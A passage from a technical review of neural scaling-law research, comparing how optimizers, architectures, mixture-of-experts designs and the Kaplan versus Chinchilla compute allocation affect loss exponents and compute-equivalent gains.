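| Muon | 0.40 | 1,148 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 110 | 0.18 | 1.90 | 2.55 |
| Scion | 0.34 | 449 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 58 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.58 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 | 3,580 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 96 | 0.16 | 2.00 | 2.61 |
| SOAP | 0.44 | 2,175 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 75 | 0.16 | 2.00 | 2.56 |

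The coefficient B varies 19-fold between optimizers, but the data term that contains it varies only 1.5-fold. The constant E varies by 0.31 nats, while the total loss varies by 0.06 nats, and rounding in the published exponents could account for much of that 0.06.

The pattern follows from the arithmetic. At 20 billion tokens, lowering β from 0.38 to 0.27 makes D^(−β) about 14 times larger, so B has to fall from 1,084 to about 80 to keep the data term the same. The fitted values of B for Muon, Shampoo and SOAP are all between 75 and 110. The change in B offsets most of the effect of the different slope. For a 250-million-parameter model trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, a curve with an exponent of 0.27 can match AdamW's data term to within 0.003 nats, which is about the difference between repeated runs. The value of B needed for this match changes with model size, but the fit can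 partly compensate by adjusting A and α.

Taken literally, the fits give AdamW a compute exponent of 0.21 and Muon one of 0.16, so AdamW would improve much faster with scale. But AdamW's irreducible loss is 2.11, which is 0.21 nats higher than Muon's, so AdamW could never match Muon once Muon's loss fell below 2.11. The fits therefore give Muon both a worse exponent and an unlimited compute gain over AdamW, which makes no sense for two optimizers used to train on the same text. In Wen and colleagues' fits, AdamW had the lower irreducible loss.

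Both studies give Muon a data exponent about a quarter lower than AdamW's, but in Volkova and colleagues' fits the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.25. They report much smaller errors, 0.04 for AdamW's exponent and 0.03 for Muon's, which they obtained by leaving out one run at a time, refitting, and taking the standard deviation of the results. Any two of these refits share nearly all their runs, so the standard deviation is much smaller than the real uncertainty. The usual correction, which gives the 0.25, multiplies it by the square root of one less than the number of runs, or about 5 here.

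The instability also occurs outside optimizer comparisons. *Skaling* (2026) finds that E is hard to estimate in any Chinchilla-style fit because the other coefficients shift to offset it. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that when several sets of parameters fit equally well, the numerical fitting method determines which set the researcher gets.

### A law with shared exponents

Volkova and colleagues' solution is to fit all five parameters to AdamW's runs and keep them for every other optimizer. Each of the others gets only two factors of its own:

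L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

A ρ_D of 2 means that each token has the same effect as two tokens under AdamW, and ρ_N is the equivalent factor for parameters. Both factors change only the coefficients. If N and D are chosen optimally for each optimizer, the compute-equivalent gain is exactly ρ_N·ρ_D at every budget, because the new optimizer behaves like AdamW with ρ_N·N parameters and ρ_D·D tokens.

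| Optimizer | ρ_N, OLMo-style | ρ_D, OLMo-style | Gain | ρ_N, LLaMA-style | ρ_D, LLaMA-style | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 | 2.0 | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.6 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.1 |
| SOAP | 0.95 | 2.57 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.7 |

The factors for model size are all close to 1, so nearly all the benefit is in the data term, where one would expect an optimizer to act. Muon's gain of 2.0 is close to Liu and colleagues' figure, and its gain of 1.4 is close to Qiu and colleagues'. Part of the disagreement between those studies may therefore come from the models and data they used. Volkova and colleagues changed the architecture and the training data together, so their results don't show which of the two matters.

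These gains are in tokens and leave out the extra time that each step takes. For the OLMo-style models, Volkova and colleagues also fitted a version that replaces D with running time on eight H100 GPUs and uses a factor ρ_C for time. Muon had a ρ_C of 1.01 and a ρ_N of 1.22, while SOAP had a ρ_C of 1.44 and a ρ_N of 0.92. Muon therefore keeps an advantage when time is counted, but it appears in ρ_N instead of ρ_C. The formula is a poor guide to the best use of a fixed amount of time, because it does not penalize larger models for getting through fewer tokens in that time.

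Estimates of Muon's overhead vary widely. Liu and colleagues put the optimizer's extra time at 1% to 3% of the forward and backward passes. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), the reference implementation of Muon took more than half of the training time. Muon won every comparison at equal data there, but AdamW was ahead in training time on the two language models. Even if the gain in tokens is constant, the gain in time can depend on scale if the optimizer's share of training time changes as models grow.

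### Whether the data support shared exponents

This law assumes that the optimizers share the same exponents, and Volkova and colleagues did not test it against a law that relaxes only that assumption. For their main empirical test, they fitted the shared law and separate laws for each optimizer to models below 1 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The shared law had less than half the error of the separate fits.

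This is a good reason to use the shared law for planning, but weak evidence that the exponents are equal. At a fixed tokens-per-parameter ratio, the test extends the range of compute only fourfold. Over that increase, an exponent difference of 0.005 changes reducible loss by 0.7%, or about 0.003 nats if the reducible loss is 0.5 nats. A law with two free parameters can also predict better than one with five, even if its assumptions are slightly wrong, because it has less freedom to fit noise.

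The errors within the fitted range suggest that at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Muon's error was 1.14 × 10^(−5) with its own law. With the shared law it was 3.13 × 10^(−4) for OLMo-style models and 7.1 × 10^(−5) for LLaMA-style models, 27 and 6 times as large. If the shared law is correct, using three fewer parameters to fit 28 runs should increase the error by only about 13%. If these are mean squared errors in log loss, the quantity that the fitting procedure minimizes, the shared law's predictions for Muon on OLMo-style models are off by about 0.045 nats on average. That is more than the advantage of roughly 0.025 nats that the law predicts for Muon at 300 million parameters and 20 billion tokens.

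Poorly transferred hyperparameters or a different balance between the terms could also cause the poor fit, so it does not show that the exponents differ. A law with a shared E and separate exponents would be more informative than either extreme, because E should depend on the text, not the optimizer.

### The range needed to detect a small difference

Sharing E would also make small differences in exponent much easier to detect. Suppose researchers train ten models with each optimizer along the compute-optimal frontier, starting at 10^19 FLOP, with budgets evenly spaced on a log scale. The exponent is about 0.154, and reducible loss at the smallest budget is 1.28 nats. Each measured loss has a random error of 0.0025 nats, about the 0.1% by which Qiu and colleagues' repeated runs differed. For an exponent difference of 0.005 to be at least twice its standard error, that error must be at most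 0.0025.

| Largest budget divided by smallest | Standard error of the difference, E known | Standard error, separate E for each optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| 100,000 | 0.0006 | 0.002 |

If E is known, a tenfold range is enough. If researchers fit E separately for each optimizer, they need a roughly 40,000-fold range, which would take the largest runs to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Liu and colleagues' runs span a factor of 16, and Volkova and colleagues' span a factor of about 900 at a fixed tokens-per-parameter ratio.

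An error in the irreducible loss E matters little if both optimizers share the same E. When one optimizer has a twofold gain, an error of 0.03 nats in the shared E shifts the difference between the exponents by only about 0.0006 over a hundredfold range. The same error in only one optimizer's E shifts it by 0.005, which is as large as the effect the researchers are looking for.

If imperfect tuning raises the random error to 0.005 nats per run, all the standard errors double, and with separate values of E even a hundred-millionfold range of scale would be slightly too narrow. Errors that grow steadily with model size are worse, because more runs don't average them out. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), which studies similar problems in laws with several power-law terms, recommends either a wider range of scale or a formula with fewer parameters. Volkova and colleagues used a formula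 with fewer parameters, but it assumes that the exponents are the same for every optimizer.

### Larger differences with SGD

Fits can reveal large differences in exponents, and the clearest examples use SGD as the baseline. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) trained five very small transformers, with widths from 64 to 160, and fitted a compute exponent of 0.021 for AdamW and 0.005 for SGD. With these exponents, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 4.7% for AdamW and 1.1% for SGD. Both exponents are well below the 0.05 that larger studies usually find for total loss, so these runs may be far from the compute-optimal frontier.

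*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) compared Muon with SGD on a model of about 100 million parameters trained on up to 10 billion tokens, choosing the best of seven learning rates for each token budget. Muon's reducible loss fell more steeply with data than SGD's. These results agree with the quadratic models, in which preconditioning improves on plain gradient descent. Neither experiment compares Muon with AdamW, which already preconditions the gradient, so neither shows that replacing AdamW would steepen the curve.

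### Exponents for the rank of representations

A much larger difference between AdamW and Muon appears in a different kind of scaling law. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, measured how many directions a network uses in its feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They collected a layer's activations, calculated the share p_i of the variance along each independent direction, and defined the hard spectral rank as

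R = 1/Σ p_i²

R is 100 if 100 directions have equal shares of the variance, but only about 4 if one direction has half the variance and the other 99 divide the rest equally.

Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2-style models with a base size of 160 million parameters on 3.15 billion tokens. They made the feed-forward layers up to eight times as wide and fitted the rank R as a power of the width. For rare tokens, which together make up about a third of the text, the exponent was 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. Doubling the width raised the rank 1.4-fold with AdamW and about twofold with Muon. The exponents are approximate, because the power law explained only 66% of the variation for AdamW and 81% for Muon. For models with a base size of 350 million parameters, the exponents were 0.39 with AdamW and 1.13 with Muon.

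These exponents describe the geometry of the activations, while the loss depends on whether the extra directions help to predict the next token, so the two can change independently. The project page, *Optimizer-Induced Spectral Scaling Laws*, lists the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) at each width. The table compares the slope of total loss against width, calculated from these perplexities, with the rank exponent for all tokens. Dion (1/16) is a version of Dion that restricts each update to a sixteenth of the possible directions.

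| Training run | Rank exponent | Loss exponent in width |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 6,000 steps | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| AdamW, 12,000 steps | 0.03 | 0.027 |
| Dion (1/16), 6,000 steps | 0.50 | 0.022 |
| Muon, 6,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.028 |

When AdamW trained for 12,000 steps instead of 6,000, its rank exponent fell nearly to zero, but its loss fell slightly faster with width. Dion had a far higher rank exponent than AdamW at 12,000 steps but a lower loss exponent. Muon's rank exponent was almost three times AdamW's at 6,000 steps, while its loss exponent was only about 13% higher. Jha and Reagen stress that models with the same loss can have very different representations.

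The loss exponents in the table measure how loss changes as the layers widen, with the number of training tokens and the rest of the network held fixed, so they are not compute exponents. AdamW may also have been poorly tuned. At the standard width, its loss was 0.21 nats higher than Muon's, more than three times the gap that Qiu and colleagues found at a similar size after tuning both optimizers. But when Jha and Reagen varied the learning rate, Muon's lowest rank exponent for rare tokens was still higher than AdamW's highest, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference in rank.

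## Experiments on architectures and recipe components

Optimizer studies can rarely detect exponent differences of a few per cent, but replacing the whole network could produce a much larger difference. The best-measured case is the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues fitted compute exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can directly access every earlier token in its context. Most smaller changes to the network or the training recipe have had little measurable effect on the exponent.

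### Parallel learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models on subsets of the same data, each about twice the size of the last. For each subset they searched for the model size with the lowest validation loss, then fitted these losses as a power of the amount of data.

In word-level language modelling, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks both had a data exponent within 1% of 0.066, despite their quite different internal structures. Two dissimilar speech recognizers shared an exponent of 0.299. The only comparison of optimizers, on a character-level language model, gave exponents of 0.0936 for SGD and 0.0954 for Adam. Adam's loss was about 5% lower throughout, which at these exponents is equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures and optimizers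 shift the learning curve without steepening it.

Hestness and colleagues measured exponents for data, however, and two optimizers with equal data exponents can have different compute exponents. The best model size grew as the 0.78 power of the data with SGD and the 0.92 power with Adam. If every run makes the same number of passes through its data, compute grows as the 1.78 power of the data with SGD and the 1.92 power with Adam. The implied compute exponents are 0.053 for SGD and 0.050 for Adam, so Adam's would be about 6% lower even though its data exponent is 2% higher. This conversion is rough because they looked for the model size that fitted the data best, not the one that reached a given loss with the least compute.

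Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, studied machine translation with up to 512 million pairs of English and German sentences. They compared three models of about 300 million parameters: a transformer with an encoder and a decoder, a decoder-only transformer, and a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. For each, they fitted

L(D) = α·(1/D + C)^p

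where C reflects the limited capacity of a model of fixed size. While data are scarce, the loss falls as D^(−p). A shared exponent p of 0.285 fitted all three models closely. The fitted coefficients imply that the hybrid needs about 8% more data than the encoder-decoder transformer for the same loss, at any scale at which data are the limit.

They imposed this shared exponent and did not report a separate one for each architecture, so they could have missed a small difference. But the method could detect a large one. When they replaced the English sentences with machine translations of the German, the exponent fell from about 0.27 to about 0.20. Filtering the data or adding random errors to it changed only the other constants.

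Neither study compared a fully recurrent network with a transformer. Hestness and colleagues used no transformers, which were brand new at the time, and Bansal and colleagues' hybrid kept a transformer encoder. Their results therefore don't contradict later findings that LSTMs and transformers have different slopes.

### Slopes that differ

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes to predict the next few frames of speech recordings, using up to 23,000 hours of voice commands. The compute exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected transformers to overtake them as models grew. With these exponents, a thousandfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM by about 3.5.

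The exponents are uncertain because the losses were close to the irreducible loss. Droppo and Elibol used an irreducible loss of 0.306 for both architectures, but their separate fit to fully trained transformers gave 0.316. According to that second fit, the transformers' total losses were only about 0.32 to 0.34, so raising the irreducible loss by 0.01 would remove a large part of the reducible loss and change both exponents.

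In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared a much wider range of designs. They trained the standard transformer, several variants and some networks without attention on C4, a cleaned collection of web text. The models had from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and trained for the same number of steps. The fitted slopes range from 0.54 for the standard transformer down to 0.08 for ALBERT, which shares parameters across its layers. The Performer, which approximates attention to save computation on long texts, has a slope of 0.25, and the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, has 0.23. They concluded that the standard transformer scales best, although other designs beat it at some sizes.

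These slopes measure how many nats of loss each tenfold increase in FLOP removes, so they are not scaling exponents. For the standard transformer, the five losses that Tay and colleagues list give a slope of 0.54 nats, but a slope of about 0.12 on log-log axes. A slope in nats gets smaller as the loss falls, so it makes an architecture look worse if its small models are already good.

The results look different when the losses are converted into compute. The table shows each design's compute-equivalent gain over the standard transformer, interpolated between the listed losses. The gated linear units column is for a transformer with a modified feed-forward layer.

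| Model size | Gated linear units | Performer | Switch Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.3 | outside the range | 1.2 |
| Small | 1.2 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| Base | 1.4 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Large | 1.3 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| XL | 1.0 | not trained | 0.7 |

The Performer scales worse than the standard transformer, needing almost three times the compute at the Small size and about 12 times at the Large size. Gated linear units give a fairly constant gain, except in the XL model. The Switch Transformer's gain rises with size until the XL model, which Tay and colleagues say they scaled poorly. That model accounts for much of the Switch Transformer's low published slope.

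Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. The gains therefore apply to increasing model size with the amount of data fixed, and they could differ along the compute-optimal frontier.

### LSTMs and transformers trained on text

Gundlach and colleagues designed their experiment to follow that frontier. They trained three families of language model on C4:

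- The modern transformer has the components that most developers now use, including rotary position encodings and normalization before each layer.
- The "Retro" transformer reverts four of these components to older versions.
- The LSTM follows a strong recipe from 2017. It has a single layer, and they removed dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because LSTMs with dropout did much worse.

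The transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each run used 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the Chinchilla ratio, so that no run would stop too early to show the lowest loss at a given budget. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the frontier from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

| Model | Compute exponent | Coefficient | R² |
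|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |

The modern transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows as the target loss falls. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. Between those two losses, the transformer's compute grows 27-fold and the LSTM's nearly 100-fold.

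The 29x figure is partly extrapolated. The LSTM's fitted line reaches 2.5 nats at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The fitted gain at that run's compute is about 15x. The experiment therefore directly supports a rise from about 8x to about 15x over a tenfold range of LSTM compute. Estimates for frontier budgets depend on the same two lines continuing for several more orders of magnitude.

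### Other explanations for the LSTM's shallow slope

The exponents differ by 0.026, far more than the published 95% interval of ±0.001 for the LSTM. That interval is probably too narrow, since many of the fitted points are neighbouring measurements from the same few training curves, but even an error ten times as large would be smaller than the difference. The remaining doubt is whether systematic errors affected one architecture more than the other.

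Irreducible loss is unlikely to explain the gap between the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues found that its value had little effect on the exponents, because these small models are still more than 2 nats above it. Raising the value shared by both architectures from 1.6 to 2.2 widens the gap from about 0.022 to 0.031. The LSTM would match the transformer's exponent only if its own irreducible loss were almost 0.9 nats higher, but separate fits gave values close to 1.9 for both architectures.

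A more serious concern is how the models grow. All of them use a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and in each model one matrix serves as both the embedding layer and the output layer. This matrix holds 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters in the largest LSTM and 12.9 million of the 29 million in the largest transformer. The transformers also grow from 2 to 16 layers as they widen, while the LSTM always has one. Most of the extra compute for a larger LSTM therefore goes into its output layer, and the slope partly reflects this way of scaling the models.

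Gundlach and colleagues found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size and had a lower exponent. This agrees with Droppo and Elibol, who got the best results from LSTMs with one layer for every 256 units of width. Under that rule, the largest LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would have between one and two layers, but a frontier-scale LSTM would have many, so a line fitted to one-layer networks may not describe the best large LSTM.

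The training setup could bias the comparison in either direction. Every training sequence had only 128 tokens, which limited how much the transformer could benefit from its access to distant text. But the LSTM's gradients ran back through only 32 tokens at a time, so they could not directly train it to use anything further back.

Gundlach and colleagues tuned the architectures with equal but limited effort. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, using about one token per parameter in each trial, and fitted a formula to the best rates. The final runs were 40 times as long as these trials. Longer runs often need lower learning rates, and the necessary correction may differ between an LSTM and a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough search at every scale might improve the LSTM's slope, and they found little published work on how to scale LSTMs. As an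 outside check on the transformer results, a separate study with the same tokenizer obtained exponents from 0.092 to 0.106.

None of these problems obviously explains the whole difference, and the speech experiments found a difference in the same direction with deeper LSTMs. The transformer's exponent was 18% higher than the LSTM's for speech and 39% higher for text. The evidence that transformers have a steeper slope is therefore fairly good, but the size of the advantage is much less certain.

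### Components added to the transformer since 2017

Gundlach and colleagues measured the newer components one at a time on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They reverted or replaced each component, retuned the learning rate, and calculated how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a total loss of 5.3 nats.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
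| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encodings | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the feed-forward layers | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

Position encodings give the network information about the order of the tokens. GeLU and SwiGLU (a kind of gated linear unit) are nonlinear functions applied within each layer. RMSNorm is a simpler version of LayerNorm, which keeps the size of a layer's activations stable.

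Multiplying these gains overestimates their combined effect. The product for the four components that differ between the modern and Retro transformers is 3.55, but the measured gain for all four together was 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. Both products are about 2.7 times too high because the second includes the same four components, so the two comparisons are not independent. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse in a network built around newer ones than it did in its original setting, so removing one component at a time exaggerates its value.

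The size of this interaction depends on how the combined gain is measured. Lines fitted to the scaling experiments gave a gain of 1.33. Individual training curves gave 2.7, and this method is closer to the one used to measure each component. The product of 3.55 is only 1.3 times as large as 2.7. The interactions are probably real, but they may be much weaker than the comparison with 1.33 implies.

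All four newer components together raised the scaling exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues treat these improvements as scale-invariant, although their own confidence intervals for the two exponents don't overlap. If the difference were real and persisted, the modern transformer's gain would grow about 1.8-fold over a millionfold increase in compute. But imperfect learning rates could also produce a difference this small. The Retro transformer also has a different learning-rate schedule, which affects the loss partway through a run, where much of this experiment's frontier lies.

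The experiment by Gundlach and colleagues tested only the combination of components, without fitting a separate scaling law for each. Their inference that each component has a negligible effect on the exponent is plausible, but the total effect could also be small because individual components have opposite effects that cancel.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested a similar distinction on small GPT-style models of two sizes. The improvements they had classed as independent of compute helped at both sizes, with a combined gain of up to 3.5x. Those they had classed as dependent on compute hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. These results fit their classification, but they are not evidence of a different exponent, because an improvement with a fixed overhead would show the same pattern and two sizes are too few to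 tell the two cases apart.

### SGD and AdamW at different batch sizes

Gundlach and colleagues also repeated their scaling experiment with SGD and found nearly the same slope as with AdamW. SGD was less stable, and its curve bent slightly in the smaller runs. They found it almost impossible to scale a transformer using SGD with batches larger than 128 sequences. Their result conflicts with the fit to five very small transformers described earlier, in which AdamW's exponent was four times SGD's.

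Batch size may be part of the reason. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens with SGD and with Adam, tuning the learning rate and momentum of both. They used batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens each. Adam did about equally well at all three batch sizes. SGD matched it with the smallest batches and fell further behind as the batches grew.

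With a fixed number of tokens, larger batches mean fewer steps, so Srećković and colleagues ran a second experiment that varied the number of steps separately. SGD kept improving with more steps and could eventually catch up with Adam. They concluded that SGD is slow at large batch sizes but does not fail. Larger batches let Adam make more progress per step, up to a point, but help SGD very little. If SGD gained nothing from a larger batch, doubling the batch size would double the number of tokens it needs.

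The effect persisted in larger models. With about 16,000 tokens per batch, SGD finished ahead of Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Adam's average of squared gradients covered only about the last 20 steps, and it might have done better with a longer average, since such small batches are noisy. Still, careful tuning closed the gap between the two optimizers, although most earlier experiments had suggested that SGD could hardly train transformers at all.

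Gundlach and colleagues also used batches of about 16,000 tokens (128 sequences of 128 tokens), so their equal slopes come from conditions that suit SGD unusually well. Developers of large models use much bigger batches to split each step across many processors and finish in a reasonable time, and they tend to increase the batch size as models grow. Adam's gain over SGD would then increase with scale, even if it stays constant at a small fixed batch size.

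Whether Adam has the better exponent thus depends on what else changes with scale. If batches can always stay small and training can take as long as it needs, Adam may bring only a small constant gain. But if larger models have to be trained in the same number of weeks, the gain could keep growing until Adam itself stops benefiting from larger batches.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many alternative versions, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Researchers agree that this saves training compute compared with a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, but they disagree about whether the saving grows with scale.

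Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense transformers widens as model size and training budget increase. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports the same trend in "efficiency leverage", its measure of the compute advantage, which also grew when the models activated a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. An earlier study by Clark and colleagues had instead found diminishing returns from routing as models grew, according to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026).

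Clark and colleagues varied the model size and the number of experts but kept the dataset fixed. As the models grow, each expert is trained on fewer examples per parameter, so the returns to extra experts could diminish for lack of data. A developer who increases the data along with the model might not see this decline.

The formula of Krajewski and colleagues shows another reason why the answer depends on the comparison. In the notation of *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), it is

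L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of active parameters and G is the granularity, which is higher when the model has more and smaller experts. Granularity appears only in the coefficient of the parameter term. If two mixture-of-experts models differ in G and each keeps its own value at every scale, the finer-grained one has a constant compute-equivalent gain, apart from the cost of routing.

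Under this law, the advantage over dense models can keep growing in two ways. Dense models may follow a law with different exponents, which would be a true difference in slope. Or developers may choose finer experts as budgets increase, so that the coefficient falls with scale. This second effect is limited because the coefficient can never fall below a. Similarly, the gain could be constant for a fixed set-up but grow when developers use the best set-up at each budget, with a smaller active fraction in larger models.

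Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts models vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues did not train any such models and assumed a constant gain of at most 2x, based on several published comparisons. They note that newer methods for choosing the number of experts might make the gain depend on scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7x, based on the training speedup of a Switch Transformer over a dense model with the same FLOP per token, and they classify the gain as dependent on compute. The losses listed by Tay and colleagues imply gains of 1.2x to 1.9x for the four smaller Switch models. The gain tends to rise with compute even though all four models have 32 experts, but they cover only a sevenfold range of compute.

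In theory, adding experts could change the scaling exponents or only the constants. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which additional experts mainly change the constants. To test which applies in practice, researchers would need to train dense and mixture-of-experts models along their own compute-optimal frontiers, once with the active fraction and granularity fixed and once with both retuned at each budget. If the gain over dense models grows with compute only in the second series, the benefit comes from a better rule for choosing the design at each scale.

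All these comparisons count FLOP, which makes mixture-of-experts models look more efficient than they are, because a developer also has to store every expert in memory and move data between the devices that hold them. Sanderson and colleagues cite this need for infrastructure as one reason for calling the method compute-dependent. A small laboratory might therefore be unable to achieve a gain that a large one can, even if the gain in FLOP is the same at both scales.

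## Dividing compute between parameters and data

A developer can make loss fall faster with compute by dividing the budget differently between model size and training data, without changing the architecture or the optimizer. The best-known example is the switch from the allocation rule of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. This switch saves a larger proportion of compute at larger scales, although the law relating loss to parameters and tokens stays the same.

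### The two rules

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, for compute C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. Ten times the compute should then go to a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. These exponents describe how to divide compute between parameters and data, so they are allocation exponents rather than scaling exponents.

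Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the allocation exponent for parameters in three ways. They found the lowest loss at each compute budget across full training curves, compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and fitted the Chinchilla law. The estimates were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should each grow about threefold when compute grows tenfold.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also directly compared its rule for choosing model size with the earlier rule from Kaplan et al. At 10^21 FLOP, the model sized by the newer rule performed clearly better. At a much larger budget, Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%. Some of that difference may come from Chinchilla's modified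 tokenizer and its use of AdamW instead of Adam.

### The compute saved

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain by assuming that the Chinchilla law is true and that a developer follows Kaplan's rule. In FLOP, the rule is

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73, D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

Substituting these into the Chinchilla law gives

L − 1.69 = 28,738·C^(−0.248) + 20.3·C^(−0.076)

where the first term comes from the limited number of parameters and the second from the limited data. With the best split, the compute needed to reach a loss L is

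C_best = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

The gain is C/C_best, where C is the compute used under a given rule and C_best is the compute the best split needs to reach the same loss. For example, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a parameter term of 0.093 nats and a data term of 0.433 nats, for a total of 0.526. The best split reaches the same total with about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain is 3.7.

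| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | Best split | Gain | Gain with refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.64 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion parameters, 0.26 trillion tokens | 0.12 trillion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 46 | 17 |

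The last column uses the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla law. With these constants, the gain still grows with scale, but by much less.

Near 6 × 10^18 FLOP, the two rules choose the same model, with about 180 million parameters. Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP the gain is at most about 1.2, so the mistake would have been hard to see in experiments in that range.

For large budgets, Gundlach and colleagues drop the parameter term and approximate the gain as a constant times C^0.508. At 10^23 FLOP, roughly where they start to use this approximation, it gives a gain of 3.0, while the full formula gives 7.3. The gap is this large because the gain depends on the 6.5th power of the reducible loss, even though the parameter term is only 13% of that loss at this budget.

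These gains are calculated from the old method's budget. Calculating effective compute means starting from the new method's budget instead, which gives larger numbers. To match a run with the best split at 10^25 FLOP, a developer following Kaplan's rule would need about 1,300 times as much compute, rather than 46 times.

The figures for 10^25 FLOP are also a long extrapolation. At that budget, Kaplan's rule would give 0.04 tokens per parameter, whereas even pairing the largest model with the smallest dataset in Hoffmann and colleagues' study would give about 0.3. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* reports that Chinchilla-style laws fitted near compute-optimal ratios had an average R² of only 0.78 on runs at other ratios. *Skaling* proposes a different formula that had lower errors than the Chinchilla law in most of its tests. On the runs furthest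 from the fitted data, the Chinchilla law's error ranged from about the same as the new formula's to six times as large.

### How the same law gives a shallower curve

Gundlach and colleagues do not class the switch from Kaplan's rule as an exponent change, but following that rule eventually makes the compute curve shallower. If parameters grow with compute as C^n, the parameter term falls as C^(−αn) and the data term as C^(−β(1−n)). These rates are equal only at the optimal n, β/(α+β). At any other n, the term that falls more slowly eventually dominates. Under Kaplan's rule, n = 0.73 and the data term falls more slowly, so the slope falls towards 0.076, about half the compute-optimal 0.154.

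Under Kaplan's rule, the slope of reducible loss falls gradually as compute grows. It is 0.153 near 6 × 10^18 FLOP, where the rule happens to be right, then 0.133 at 10^20, 0.106 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 0.087 at 10^25, where the data term makes up 94% of the reducible loss.

Suppose a researcher knew the losses of models trained under each rule between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, but not how their compute was split between parameters and data. Power laws fitted to the two sets of losses would have exponents of about 0.105 and 0.154. The first fit would look trustworthy because its R² would be about 0.997 despite the curvature. The researcher could easily attribute the difference in exponents to a better architecture or optimizer.

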